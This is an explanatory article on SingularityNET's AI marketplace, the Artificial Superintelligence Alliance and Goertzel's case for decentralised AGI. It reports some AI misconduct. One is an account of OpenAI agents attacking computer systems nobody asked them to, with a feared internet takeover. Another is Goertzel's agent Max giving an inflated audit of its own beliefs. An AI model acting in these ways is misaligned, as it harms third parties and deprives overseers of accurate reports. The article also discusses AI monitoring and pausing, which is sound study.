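# SingularityNET and Ben Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI

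## What is SingularityNET, and how does its AI marketplace work?

SingularityNET is an online marketplace where developers sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) programs and buyers pay in a digital token. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson and others founded it in 2017. Goertzel presents it as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across most subjects at about the level of a person. He wants AGI to run on computers with many different owners, with no single company or state in control.

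Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics and helped to popularise the term AGI. In the late 1990s his project Webmind tried to run large numbers of pattern-recognising programs across the internet. The technology of the time was inadequate, as Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues recount in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), and he moved to a more compact design, part of which became the open-source system OpenCog in 2008. His interest in spreading AI across many machines was partly political. In 2023 he recalled putting up a web page in 1995 that announced a future run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform. He also recalled thinking, well before blockchains existed, that distributed control would keep early AGI away from centralised bodies with narrow goals, though he conceded that the politics stayed in the background of what he published at the time. He later became chief scientist of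 Hanson Robotics where, according to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*, he led the software team behind the humanoid robot Sophia.

The marketplace uses a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep so that no single party can alter it. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. SingularityNET chose the Ethereum blockchain, which can also store smart contracts. These are programs that carry out an agreement, for instance by releasing a payment once a condition is met.

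Sophia, titled "Chief Humanoid", announced the token sale at a technology conference in Lisbon. The organisers put 500 million tokens on sale, to be used for buying and selling AI services and for voting on how to run the network, according to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017). The public sale that December raised $36 million in under sixty seconds. The company's press release, reprinted by FinSMEs (2017), put total demand at $361 million. Goertzel wrote on his website, in *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The Sociable (2019) reported that a test version of the marketplace, aimed at businesses and developers, opened on Ethereum on 28 February 2019. The token, at first confusingly named AGI and later AGIX, has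 since been replaced by FET, the token of a partner project.

The founders' white paper proposed an open market in which anyone could offer an AI service. SingularityNET (2019) wrote in the paper's second version that the benefits of AI "should not accrue only to a small set of ...". The larger aim was a network in which general intelligence might emerge from many narrow services hiring one another. Bitcoin Magazine quotes the white paper on AI agents that "exchange work and subcontract", and Goertzel told Verdict AI in 2017 that separate AIs play Go, drive cars and check for credit card fraud, and that somebody needs to connect them.

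In *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018) call trade between narrow AI programs a "potentially viable" route to general AI. They argue that such a network needs to work out which members deserve credit for a good result, and that a reputation system could do this. The requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain how trade between narrow programs would produce general intelligence.

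### Following one purchase

According to SingularityNET, a seller first lists the service in the registry, a smart contract that buyers can search by organisation, service name or tag. The AI program stays on the seller's server. The seller also runs a small program alongside it, called the daemon, which authorises callers, passes their requests to the AI and collects payment.

Buyers pay through an escrow contract, which holds their tokens until the seller has earned them. SingularityNET's documentation, *MultiPartyEscrow contract*, describes the procedure. Suppose a translation service charges 0.5 tokens a call and a buyer wants 30 calls.

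1. The buyer deposits 100 tokens in the escrow contract, which also serves as a wallet. Anything not yet committed to a seller can come out again.
2. The buyer opens a payment channel to the seller, commits 20 of the 100 tokens to it and sets an expiry date. The blockchain records this.
3. With the first call, the buyer's software sends the seller a signed message that authorises a payment of 0.5 tokens. The message with the second call authorises 1.0, and the one with the third 1.5. Each states the running total, so the seller needs only the latest. None of them touches the blockchain.
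4. The daemon checks the signature, the amount and whether the channel holds enough to cover it. The AI then runs on the seller's server and returns the translation.
5. After the thirtieth call the seller presents the last message, for 15 tokens, to the escrow contract, which pays out. The seller can send the remaining 5 tokens back to the buyer or leave them in the channel for later calls.

Thirty sales have taken three blockchain transactions: the deposit, the opening of the channel and the claim. The design keeps the number low because every transaction on Ethereum costs a fee and takes time to confirm. Sellers can claim as often as they like, and the channel's serial number changes after each claim so that no one can redeem the same message twice. If a seller disappears, the buyer can take back all the money left in the channel at the expiry date.

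The buyer risks little at any one time, because a seller who takes a payment and returns nothing gains only 0.5 tokens. But the escrow contract checks only signatures and amounts. If the translation is gibberish, the seller can still redeem the payment message, and the buyer's remedy is to stop using the service.

A buyer can also be another AI service. For example, if the translation service receives scanned pages, which it cannot read, it can hire a text-recognition service at 0.2 tokens a page. It opens its own channel and signs running totals, as any buyer would. After 30 pages it has taken in 15 tokens, paid out 6 and kept 9, and the original customer has dealt with one seller at one price. Deciding which service should hire which is harder than handling the payments. In 2023 SingularityNET was still developing a tool for this, called AI-DSL, which would read descriptions of each service's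 inputs, outputs and purpose and assemble chains of services on request.

### Reputation

Since the escrow contract cannot judge quality, buyers need another way to tell good sellers from bad. SingularityNET's researchers designed a formula for this called "weighted liquid rank", which Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, set out in detail. For each period, the system takes every rating that a seller received and computes:

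S = sum of (rating × payment × rater's own reputation)

It rescales S to lie between 0 and 1 across all sellers and blends it with the seller's previous score:

new score = C × old score + (1 − C) × S

C, which the researchers call conservatism, sets how much a seller's old score counts. "Weighted" refers to the payment term and "liquid" to the rater's reputation. A customer with a reputation of 0.8 who pays 10 tokens and gives the top rating of 1.0 adds 8 to the sum. A fake customer with a reputation of 0.1 who pays 0.1 tokens and gives the same rating adds 0.01, so it would take 800 fake reviews to match the honest one. With C at 0.5, a seller whose old score was 0.4 and whose rescaled sum is 0.8 moves to 0.6.

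*A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) reports the main test, a simulation of 1,000 traders over six months. A tenth of the traders were sellers, and a fifth were dishonest. Dishonest traders made ten times as many transactions as honest ones, mostly to praise one another. Honest buyers who fell for a scam rated the scammer zero. The researchers varied how much larger the average honest purchase was than the average fraudulent one, and tried nine combinations of C and the starting score for newcomers. They measured scammers' "profit" as takings from honest buyers divided by what the scammers spent.

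| Honest purchase compared with fraudulent one | Scammers' profit without the system | Scammers' profit with it | Honest spending lost without the system | Honest spending lost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times larger | 22.2% | 8.3–17.7% | 0.06% | 0.03–0.06% |
| 20 times larger | 4.4% | 3.2–7.7% | 0.06% | 0.06–0.14% |
| 10 times larger | 2.2% | 2.1–37.1% | 0.06% | 0.07–1.32% |

When fake purchases were very cheap compared with real ones, the system cut scammers' profit under every combination of settings. When honest purchases were only ten times larger than fake ones, scammers' profit was about 2% both without the system and under its best settings, and rose to 37% under the worst. Honest buyers in that market lost more to scams under all nine settings than without the system.

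An operator would also need to know what sort of market it had before tuning the formula, because giving the past little weight produced some of the lowest scam profits in the first market and some of the highest in the last. The middle values that Kolonin and colleagues recommend are a fair compromise, with scam profits of 12.1% in the first market and 2.2% in the last.

The simulation also left out the "liquid" term, which is half of the formula, because its buyers never sold anything and so had no reputations of their own. That term matters most in the market SingularityNET has in mind, where services hire one another. In *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity*, Kolonin, Duong and colleagues (2022) did simulate a market where 90% of traders both bought and sold. Buyer satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.89 when buyers spread purchases in proportion to sellers' scores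 and 0.76 when they always chose the top-scoring seller. The researchers report satisfaction and inequality for this market but give no figures for losses to scammers.

### What the blockchain adds, and who uses it

In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (2025), Rischan Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, reviews the leading AI tokens and doubts that they decentralise much. He points out that the computation happens off the blockchain, so the blockchain's guarantees cover only the payment. A buyer on SingularityNET has to trust that the seller ran the advertised model. In his view, many such projects reproduce the structure of an ordinary AI service and add token payments and voting.

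Mafrur credits SingularityNET with payment channels that address a real bottleneck, escrow that lets strangers trade, and services that can call and pay one another without a person in between. He describes adoption as gradual but growing, with uses in medical research, translation and robotics, but he also finds that many of the services differ little from what is available elsewhere on the web and that transaction volumes "remain modest". His criticism about computation seems right for the purchase described above. One answer, which The Sociable reported in 2019, is that the decentralised foundation will become crucial only once more powerful AI arrives. Anyone who gives that answer concedes most of Mafrur's point about the present.

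Totals for services, calls or revenue are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is thin. Etherscan, a site that displays Ethereum's records, showed 25 transactions on the main escrow contract between 6 March and 11 April 2025. Buyers deposited tokens, opened and topped up channels, and withdrew money, but no seller claimed a payment. This is consistent with there being little trade but cannot prove it, because individual calls never appear on the blockchain, sellers may let their claims build up, and some trade may have gone through other contracts. The project has not been abandoned, since Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded an update to the daemon's code on 1 March 2026. Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that no decentralised network for AI had been widely adopted.

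Software that pays other software has meanwhile arrived by another route. x402 is a payment method built into ordinary web requests. A server answers a request with the web's long-standing code 402, "Payment Required", and a price; the buyer's program sends the request again with a signed payment attached, and an intermediary submits the payment to a blockchain. There is no special AI token. Buyers pay in stablecoins, which are tokens that hold a fixed value against the dollar. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted 66.1 million x402 payments over 157 days to late August 2026, from about 163,000 buyers to about 50,000 sellers. (They work for Circle, which issues the most-used of these stablecoins.)

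The x402 payments totalled only $6.1 million, about $39,000 a day, and the median payment was one cent. Of 136,646 buyers active in one 90-day period, only 3,656 bought anything in the following month, although the true share who returned may be higher because one owner can use many wallets. Still, this is the machine-to-machine trade that SingularityNET's founders described in 2017, and it has grown without their token or registry. The average fee for settling an x402 payment was about 1.7 cents, more than the median payment. SingularityNET's payment channels look better on this point because they can bundle calls into one settlement and avoid a fee on each call.

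Fake reputation is also a problem on x402, and the Anduin results are relevant to SingularityNET's formula. A scammer who pays a second wallet of his own gets the money back, less the fee. When Ramji and colleagues ranked sellers by how much a buyer's fellow customers had spent with them, an attacker could take first place for about two cents. Weighting ratings by payment deters fraud only if the scammer actually loses the money he pays. The 2019 simulation assumed that scammers spent little on each fake purchase. A scammer willing to pass larger sums between his own wallets would move the market from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. The "liquid" term might limit the damage, but the simulation did not test it.

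As a remedy, Ramji and colleagues propose counting only trust that flows from sellers the buyer has already paid, so that an attacker has to spend money with honest sellers first. Under this rule, taking first place for all 813 buyers in their test cost $8,259, a fifth of everything those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under a common method that counts shared customers.

### Hyperon

The marketplace sells other people's AI, while Goertzel's own attempt at AGI is separate software called Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. Hyperon stores its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network in which a link can join several items at once or point to another link. Programs written in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are stored there too, so they can inspect and rewrite one another and themselves. Hyperon is designed to let neural networks, logical reasoning and programs that evolve by trial and selection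 all work on the contents of the Atomspace, with each method helping when another stops making progress. Goertzel and colleagues believe that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level AGI on their own, but that a combination of this kind could. By 2023 they had tested a version of the Atomspace distributed across five servers, with 300 million items, and called the response times encouraging.

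They planned to wrap each part of a Hyperon system as a SingularityNET service so that parts on different owners' machines could work together. The project's later blockchain, ASI:Chain, has the same purpose. But they write that Hyperon "can operate perfectly well without any of these" tools. Without them, it would run on ordinary server farms behind firewalls and would have trouble connecting parts that belong to different people. By its designers' own account, then, the blockchain affects who can own and run the system but does not supply its intelligence.

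The place of AGI in the marketplace has shifted as well. The 2023 paper still mentions intelligence that might emerge at the network level. But in the same paper, Jan Horlings, SingularityNET's chief product officer, describes a more conventional arrangement in which Hyperon is one very capable general service, listed for sale among many smaller ones.

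## What happened to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance?

In March 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol announced that they would merge their tokens and work together as the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Ocean left in October 2025, and a month later Fetch.ai sued it over tokens worth more than $100 million. The Alliance still exists, but the price of its token has fallen a lot.

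The partners' products fitted together reasonably well. Fetch.ai makes software agents that negotiate and trade for their owners. Ocean runs a data market where, as Mafrur explains, buyers can train an AI on a dataset without seeing the raw contents. SingularityNET brought its marketplace and Hyperon. In principle, a Fetch.ai agent could find medical data through Ocean, hire a SingularityNET service to analyse it and pay everyone in one token. Previously, each platform had required its own token, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* quotes Ocean's chief executive, Bruce Pon, who called the shared token "the glue to orchestrate all actors with common incentives". Mayer Brown put the expected value of all the merged tokens at about $7.5 billion.

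Token holders had approved the plan by April. The margin was wide, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain vendor. It isn't clear that all three groups voted. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, which summarises the later lawsuit, mentions votes by FET and AGIX holders but none by holders of OCEAN, Ocean's token.

The organisations themselves remained separate. According to tastycrypto's *Superintelligence Alliance*, each foundation kept its legal identity, its staff and its freedom to pursue decentralised AI as it saw fit. A governing council sat above them, with Fetch.ai's Humayun Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Pon and his co-founder Trent McConaghy representing Ocean. The alliance also had a company in Singapore, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd., and Ocean, as a member, appointed directors to its board.

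### Three tokens into one

FET became the common token. From July 2024 holders could exchange each AGIX for 0.433350 FET, according to BlockEden.xyz, and each OCEAN for 0.433226 FET, the rate in ASI Alliance's *What does this mean for my $OCEAN tokens?*. A person with 1,000 AGIX would receive 433.35 FET. In the conversion that later caused the trouble, Ocean's community treasury exchanged 661,218,319 OCEAN:

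661,218,319 × 0.433226 ≈ 286,457,000 FET

The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that conversion was voluntary in practice and that unconverted tokens stayed valid, although Mayer Brown had described the proposed conversion as mandatory. People who kept their tokens on an exchange had less choice, because exchanges were due to convert them automatically. The partners only partly completed the plan to rename FET as ASI. They adopted the new name but issued no new smart contract, and most exchanges kept listing the token as FET. In September 2024 a fourth project joined, CUDOS, which had a network of rentable computers. Its token was also to merge into FET.

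### Ocean leaves

On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance with immediate effect. The Block reports that Ocean wanted independent funding and more flexibility for its holders. It also planned to spend part of the profits from spin-off companies on buying and destroying OCEAN tokens, which would make the remaining ones scarcer. The Alliance replied publicly that "transitions are natural". But its board was already seeking legal advice, according to ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*.

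The quarrel was over Ocean's "community" tokens, about 700 million OCEAN. According to the lawsuit, Ocean had promised that smart contracts would reward contributors with these tokens, under the control of OceanDAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body that its members are supposed to run through votes and smart contracts. In late June 2025 OceanDAO's assets went to a new Cayman Islands entity, Ocean Expeditions, and the conversion into FET began around 1 July. Ocean doesn't dispute the transfer but says that the OceanDAO collective set up the Cayman structure itself, as ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* notes.

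Bubblemaps (2025), a firm that traces transfers between blockchain wallets, followed the tokens. Unchained reported that by 14 October nearly 270 million of the 286 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to an over-the-counter dealer, who arranges large trades privately. Owners usually send tokens to such places to sell them, but these transfers do not prove a sale. The lawsuit alleges that about 263 million were sold, more than a tenth of the FET in circulation.

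Sheikh accused Ocean of misleading its community and taking the reward tokens for itself. *Ocean Protocol’s Sudden Exit from ASI Alliance Triggers Legal Action* (Okoth, 2025) reports that he promised to pay for class actions in at least three jurisdictions. He also offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who controlled OceanDAO's wallet. Goertzel said only that some of Ocean's actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him and that he would leave the legal questions to lawyers.

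Ocean denied wrongdoing. According to BeInCrypto, it argues that Ocean Expeditions is independent, holds the treasury for the community's benefit and never signed the merger agreement, so Ocean Expeditions owes the Alliance nothing. This might defeat a claim under the agreement, but it doesn't address the charge that Ocean misled people who bought or converted tokens because they believed the treasury was reserved for rewards.

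Ocean in turn said that Fetch.ai still owed 110.9 million FET to the contract that exchanges OCEAN for FET. At the official rate, that would be enough to convert about 256 million OCEAN, close to the 270 million that holders had not yet converted, so the alleged debt matters to anyone who might still want to convert. Ocean also accused both former partners of selling large amounts of FET themselves.

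### Did Ocean give the tokens back?

On 23 October Sheikh offered to drop all legal claims if Ocean returned the 286 million FET. Some outlets then reported a deal. The news site Cointelegraph posted that Ocean "will return" the tokens, and the headline of a Japanese report by bitbank, *Fetch.aiとOcean Protocol、1億2,000万ドル相当のFETトークン返還で合意*, announced an agreement, although the text describes only Sheikh's offer. Four days after the offer, Ocean said publicly that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, not the Alliance. On 4 November Fetch.ai and three token holders sued. No evidence has emerged that Ocean returned any tokens, and the lawsuit would make little sense if it had sent them back.

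The plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York against Ocean, OceanDAO, Ocean Expeditions and three founders. They allege fraud and breach of contract, among other things, and want the defendants to pay damages and surrender the profits. Ocean's lawyer called it "a very strange lawsuit" and said it was made for social media. In February 2026 the founders argued that the court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over a decentralised organisation. Law360's case page, *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, lists no later steps and no ruling on the allegations.

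### Why did FET fall?

By 2026 the Alliance's tokens had a market value of $541 million, about 93% below the $7.5 billion expected at the merger. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure included every token, even any not yet in circulation. The plaintiffs blame the fall on Ocean's token sales and the fear of more, while Ocean blamed the wider market as well as its former partners' selling.

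The timing partly supports Ocean, but neither side's account explains the whole fall in FET's price. A value of $7.5 billion spread over the planned 2.63 billion tokens comes to about $2.85 each. Unchained's report values the treasury's 286 million FET at $191 million, or $0.67 each. If that was the price when the treasury converted, FET had already lost about three-quarters of its value before Ocean had any of these tokens to sell. By 16 October the price had fallen further, to $0.30, and sales on the scale alleged could well have contributed to that later drop.

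### How a token pays for research

SingularityNET cares about the token's price because it pays for some of its development in tokens. In the 2026 podcast episode *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told the host, Liron Shapira, that SingularityNET set aside tokens at the 2017 sale and uses them to pay developers whose code runs on the platform.

At $2.85 a token, a developer paid $100,000 a year costs about 35,000 FET a year. If nearly all the tokens are in circulation, the 2026 market value implies a price of about $0.21. At that price, the same developer costs about 486,000 FET a year. A reserve that would have lasted fourteen years at the first price would last one year at the second. Developers also have to sell at least some of their tokens to live on, which pushes the price down further.

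Goertzel expects customers to create new demand for tokens. In his example, a professional pays $500 a month for an AI system that helps with coding, mathematics or business strategy. The system converts the subscription into tokens behind the scenes, and the customer's AI agent can spend some of them to hire other agents. He told Shapira that this idea was "kind of fanciful" in 2017 and that everyone now accepts it.

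He is right that software now pays other software, as the x402 figures show. But x402 buyers use stablecoins, and it isn't obvious why an agent would prefer a token whose price can halve in a few months. The sums would also be modest at first. A thousand subscribers at $500 a month would bring in $6 million a year, about 1% of the token's market value in 2026. If each agent sold its tokens as soon as it earned them, the sales would cancel most of the buying, so subscriptions would support the price only if people or agents had a reason to hold the tokens.

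### What is left of the Alliance

After Ocean left, the alliance's members were SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS. On 13 November 2025 they released an early version of ASI:Chain for developers and the first alpha version of Hyperon, as *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Unveils DevNet For AI-Native Blockchain Applications* reports. ASI:Chain is a blockchain meant to link Hyperon systems on different machines, and it uses MeTTa for its smart contracts.

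BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) reported in April that a public test network would follow during 2026 and the full network in late 2026 or early 2027. Goertzel also gave the end of 2026 as the target. As of early December 2026, no launch has been confirmed. Outside opinion is unenthusiastic. Hayes, in *Beyond the Token Merger*, cites an independent audit that found 62 missing capabilities and describes a widening gap between the Alliance's marketing and its verified adoption.

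In September 2026 a thief exposed a more basic weakness in the Alliance's projects, which use bridges to move tokens between blockchains. A bridge typically locks or destroys tokens on one chain and issues the same number on another once an authorised key has signed. According to Rekt (2026), the attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure and obtained valid signatures. The attacker used these to create 900 million AGIX from nothing and to drain 8.7 million existing FET from Fetch.ai's bridge, as Toon (2026) reported in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*. The thief made about $2.25 million, and the price of AGIX collapsed for people who had kept theirs instead of converting it.

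The theft extended well beyond the bridges. White's *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* describes losses from sixteen wallets across three companies and almost $290,000 from a payroll contract. Toon also reports a warning from the analytics firm Bitquery that most of the signing keys had not been changed. Sharing the blockchain among thousands of computers gave no protection, because it accepted anything signed with the keys, and the keys were accessible from one company's servers.

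Goertzel has meanwhile started another organisation, OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence). He told Shapira that his work was "outgrowing" the decentralised infrastructure project and needed far more computing power and people. OpenBGI is to have a for-profit arm and a non-profit arm, each with its own money and staff. It will develop Hyperon and sell applications to businesses, and Goertzel expects it to be the biggest user of SingularityNET's network. He says it is set up the way OpenAI should have been, with agreements meant to stop the commercial arm from crushing the non-profit once AGI arrives. He and his colleagues were still drafting those agreements when he spoke, so nobody can yet judge whether they would work.

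OpenBGI will also raise money, though Goertzel does not aim to raise as much as Anthropic or OpenAI. He hopes to make up the difference with volunteer programmers, as Linux did, and with spare computing capacity on people's phones and laptops. The plan is sensible for an organisation with limited funds, but it also suggests that token sales and token payments have not been enough to build AGI.

### Who held the power?

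Founders and foundations made the important decisions. They negotiated the merger, sat on the council and appointed directors. Ocean left by serving notice, and the accounts of its exit mention no vote of token holders. Mafrur describes SingularityNET's governance as a mix of votes by AGIX holders and oversight by its foundation. The Alliance seems to have given foundations more control than that.

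Ocean's holders could refuse to convert their tokens, and 37,334 addresses still held OCEAN when Ocean left the Alliance. Ocean reported that about 81% of the supply had been converted, but that figure overstates how widely holders supported the merger. If the remaining 19% was 270 million OCEAN, about 1.15 billion had been converted, and more than half of that, 661 million, came from the community treasury. Without the treasury, the converted share falls to about 64%. Sheikh, the Alliance's chairman, was offering a reward for the names of whoever controlled the treasury's tokens.

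Exchanges also had power, though it was less obvious. A token is worth much less to people if they cannot easily trade it, whatever its holders have voted for. Binance announced that it would stop crediting deposits of OCEAN sent over Ethereum from 20 October 2025, and Ocean had to invite exchanges that had dropped its token to relist it.

ASI:Chain is supposed to be more democratic. In DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel lists time locks, which delay changes so that people can object, and delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect the operators who run the chain. Holders normally get votes in proportion to their tokens. If FET were the voting token, the 286 million FET that Ocean's treasury received would have carried about 11% of the votes, enough to sway many elections.

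## Why does Goertzel think decentralised AGI is safer than corporate or state control?

Goertzel expects somebody to build AGI within a few years, and he would rather it ran on a network with many owners than inside a company or an army. His fullest statement of the case is a 2026 essay, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He defended much of it that year in his debate with Shapira, who is far more pessimistic about AI. The argument has five steps:

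1. AGI is coming soon. Goertzel still thinks 2029 is a good estimate.
2. No benevolent world authority will control its pace. He told Shapira that this was "a pleasant idea to science fictionally speculate about".
3. The most dangerous period lies between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. During that time people will try to use AGI for their own ends, and rival governments may push their AIs to rewrite themselves as fast as possible.
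4. A company's AGI would serve profit and a state's would serve dominance. The values an AGI starts with would also tend to last as it improves itself.
5. An open network, which anyone can inspect and whose participants share control, is therefore the better bet.

Goertzel writes that decentralisation "simply rules out certain pathologies" and leaves room for others. He also sets a low target, "acatastrophe", meaning AI that never destroys, enslaves or torments humanity, whether or not it shares our values. He criticises Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for wanting to give superintelligence "maternal instincts". Goertzel thinks it is much harder to instil something so human in an alien mind than to build a system that people can inspect and correct.

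Events in September 2026 mostly support the second step. Twenty countries and the European Union asked the United Nations for an AI watchdog (Linford, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*, 2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios then told the Security Council that the US "totally rejects" global AI rules. But the US and China also opened talks on AI safety (Linford, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*, 2026). If those two governments agreed, they could slow AI down a good deal without any world authority.

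### What Anthropic and OpenAI want instead

Goertzel wrote his essay in reply to documents Anthropic and OpenAI published in June 2026. Both companies were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI with less and less human involvement.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The extra time would let safety research and public institutions catch up. A real pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to take part, according to the passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Each lab would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic compared this with nuclear arms control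 but conceded that such agreements took decades to build.

Goertzel calls the proposal "less of a plan and more of a wish with a footnote". That's a little harsh, since Anthropic was asking for preparations and did not claim that a pause was ready to use. His better objection is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes countries richer, so poor countries would have a strong reason to refuse a pause. However, a July report covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends that the US and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that superintelligence arrives over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

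Goertzel sums up OpenAI's position as racing ahead defensively and making sure "the right country wins". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to protect America's lead in computing power and to make AI's defensive uses grow faster than its offensive ones. But OpenAI also wants democratic governments rather than companies to decide the pace of AI. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release, and independent auditors would check developers every year.

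Goertzel is right that the centre could not block a release. If the centre ran out of time, the developer could go ahead without it. He also points out that the customer, which may be a defence department, decides how to use an AI system, whatever its developer intended. OpenAI later wrote that if it could not meet certain safety bars without slowing down, the bars should come first.

In September Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

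Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn how alignment fails. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

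Goertzel answered two days after Altman's reply appeared, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He agrees that companies are proceeding without enough care, but he thinks Amodei's sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He describes evil as something that happens to people and organisations, himself included, when competition for resources pushes them out of balance. He therefore considers it a mistake to look for the right people to trust with AGI.

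This is a good reason for outsiders to check Anthropic's promises, but a self-interested proposal can still be good. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei, whose company he thinks is winning the race, and sees regulation as the remedy. Goertzel's theory of evil also applies to his own network, because its members would compete for resources like everyone else.

### The seven conditions

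In the essay, Goertzel argues that neither "slow or fast" nor "central or spread out" settles the matter. The safer choice depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

- **Chokepoint:** does AGI need giant data centres that governments can find and watch?
- **Observability:** can people see what it is doing?
- **Takeoff:** does it improve gradually or in a sudden leap?
- **Forkability:** can someone run a private copy?
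- **Lead-scaling:** does the large network stay ahead of such copies?
- **Offence–defence:** does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more?
- **Stewardship:** do the people in charge want what is good for humanity, and are they competent?

Goertzel believes that the answers to all seven questions would be favourable for Hyperon running on ASI:Chain, or at least better than for the alternatives. The answers on forkability, lead-scaling and offence–defence depend on what people could do outside the network. The evidence on the other four is mixed.

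### Does AGI need giant data centres?

A verified pause is practical only if the most capable AI comes from a few enormous data centres. Goertzel says Hyperon would not depend on such data centres. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals back through the whole network, so the machines training them have to exchange a lot of data quickly. Goertzel wants to replace it with predictive coding, in which each part of the network learns mainly from its local errors. Training could then run on ordinary server farms or large numbers of ordinary computers.

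Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give him some support. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares models using benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. It puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Leads this short are a serious problem for any plan that depends on one country or company staying well ahead. The small gap is evidence that finished models spread quickly, but because large firms train both kinds of model, it isn't evidence that people can train them without a large data centre.

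Hyperon hasn't supplied that evidence either. Goertzel told Shapira that the infrastructure for running it at scale "basically works" and that his team was moving a couple of decades of prototypes onto it. He also said researchers had not yet scaled up the alternatives to backpropagation, and that his project needed "a lot more compute".

A further difficulty is that Goertzel treats the lack of a chokepoint as a fact everybody will have to live with, even though Hyperon is meant to remove that chokepoint. If AGI needs giant data centres, governments could monitor them and a pause might work. Hyperon's success would help to take that option away. Goertzel could reply that somebody else would eventually find a way to build AGI without giant data centres. That is plausible, but the years before they found it would still be useful.

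### Can people see what it is doing?

Large language models are hard to inspect, and Goertzel says people have to infer the models' goals from their behaviour. Hyperon should be easier to inspect because a person could read its chains of logical inference, search its store of knowledge and examine the programs it evolves.

Goertzel's current agents have only a little of this advantage. OmegaClaw, his team's software for building AI agents, combines a language model with memory and reasoning based on Hyperon's Atomspace. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he writes that the first of these agents, Max Botnick, runs on "vanilla LLMs" with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon on top. Much of the processing therefore still happens in the language model, which is the hardest part to inspect. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he says his team is moving control out of the language model step by step.

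Max's audit of its own beliefs shows why the internal records may not be enough. A developer asked the agent to audit its beliefs about itself, and it listed seven as honestly as it could. Its own check found nothing wrong. Goertzel says five of the seven turned out to be inflated when a colleague challenged the list, though Max credited the colleague in a later message with catching only two. The agent had kept beliefs from different contexts apart, so it didn't notice the conflicts.

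Goertzel was working with several language models on a mathematical paper about honesty in AI, and Max's objection led him to add a limit on hidden dishonesty. In simplified form:

hidden dishonesty ≤ (errors and audit costs) ÷ (λθ − B)

Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden conflicts that audits expose, and B reflects the burden of honest repair. The limit works only if λθ is greater than B. If B is 1 and θ is 0.286, Max's figure for the colleague's audit, the penalty must exceed about 3.5. If θ is zero, no penalty is large enough, because the agent can't avoid faults it can't detect. Goertzel calls the paper "a random AI-gen quickie", but its basic point is reasonable.

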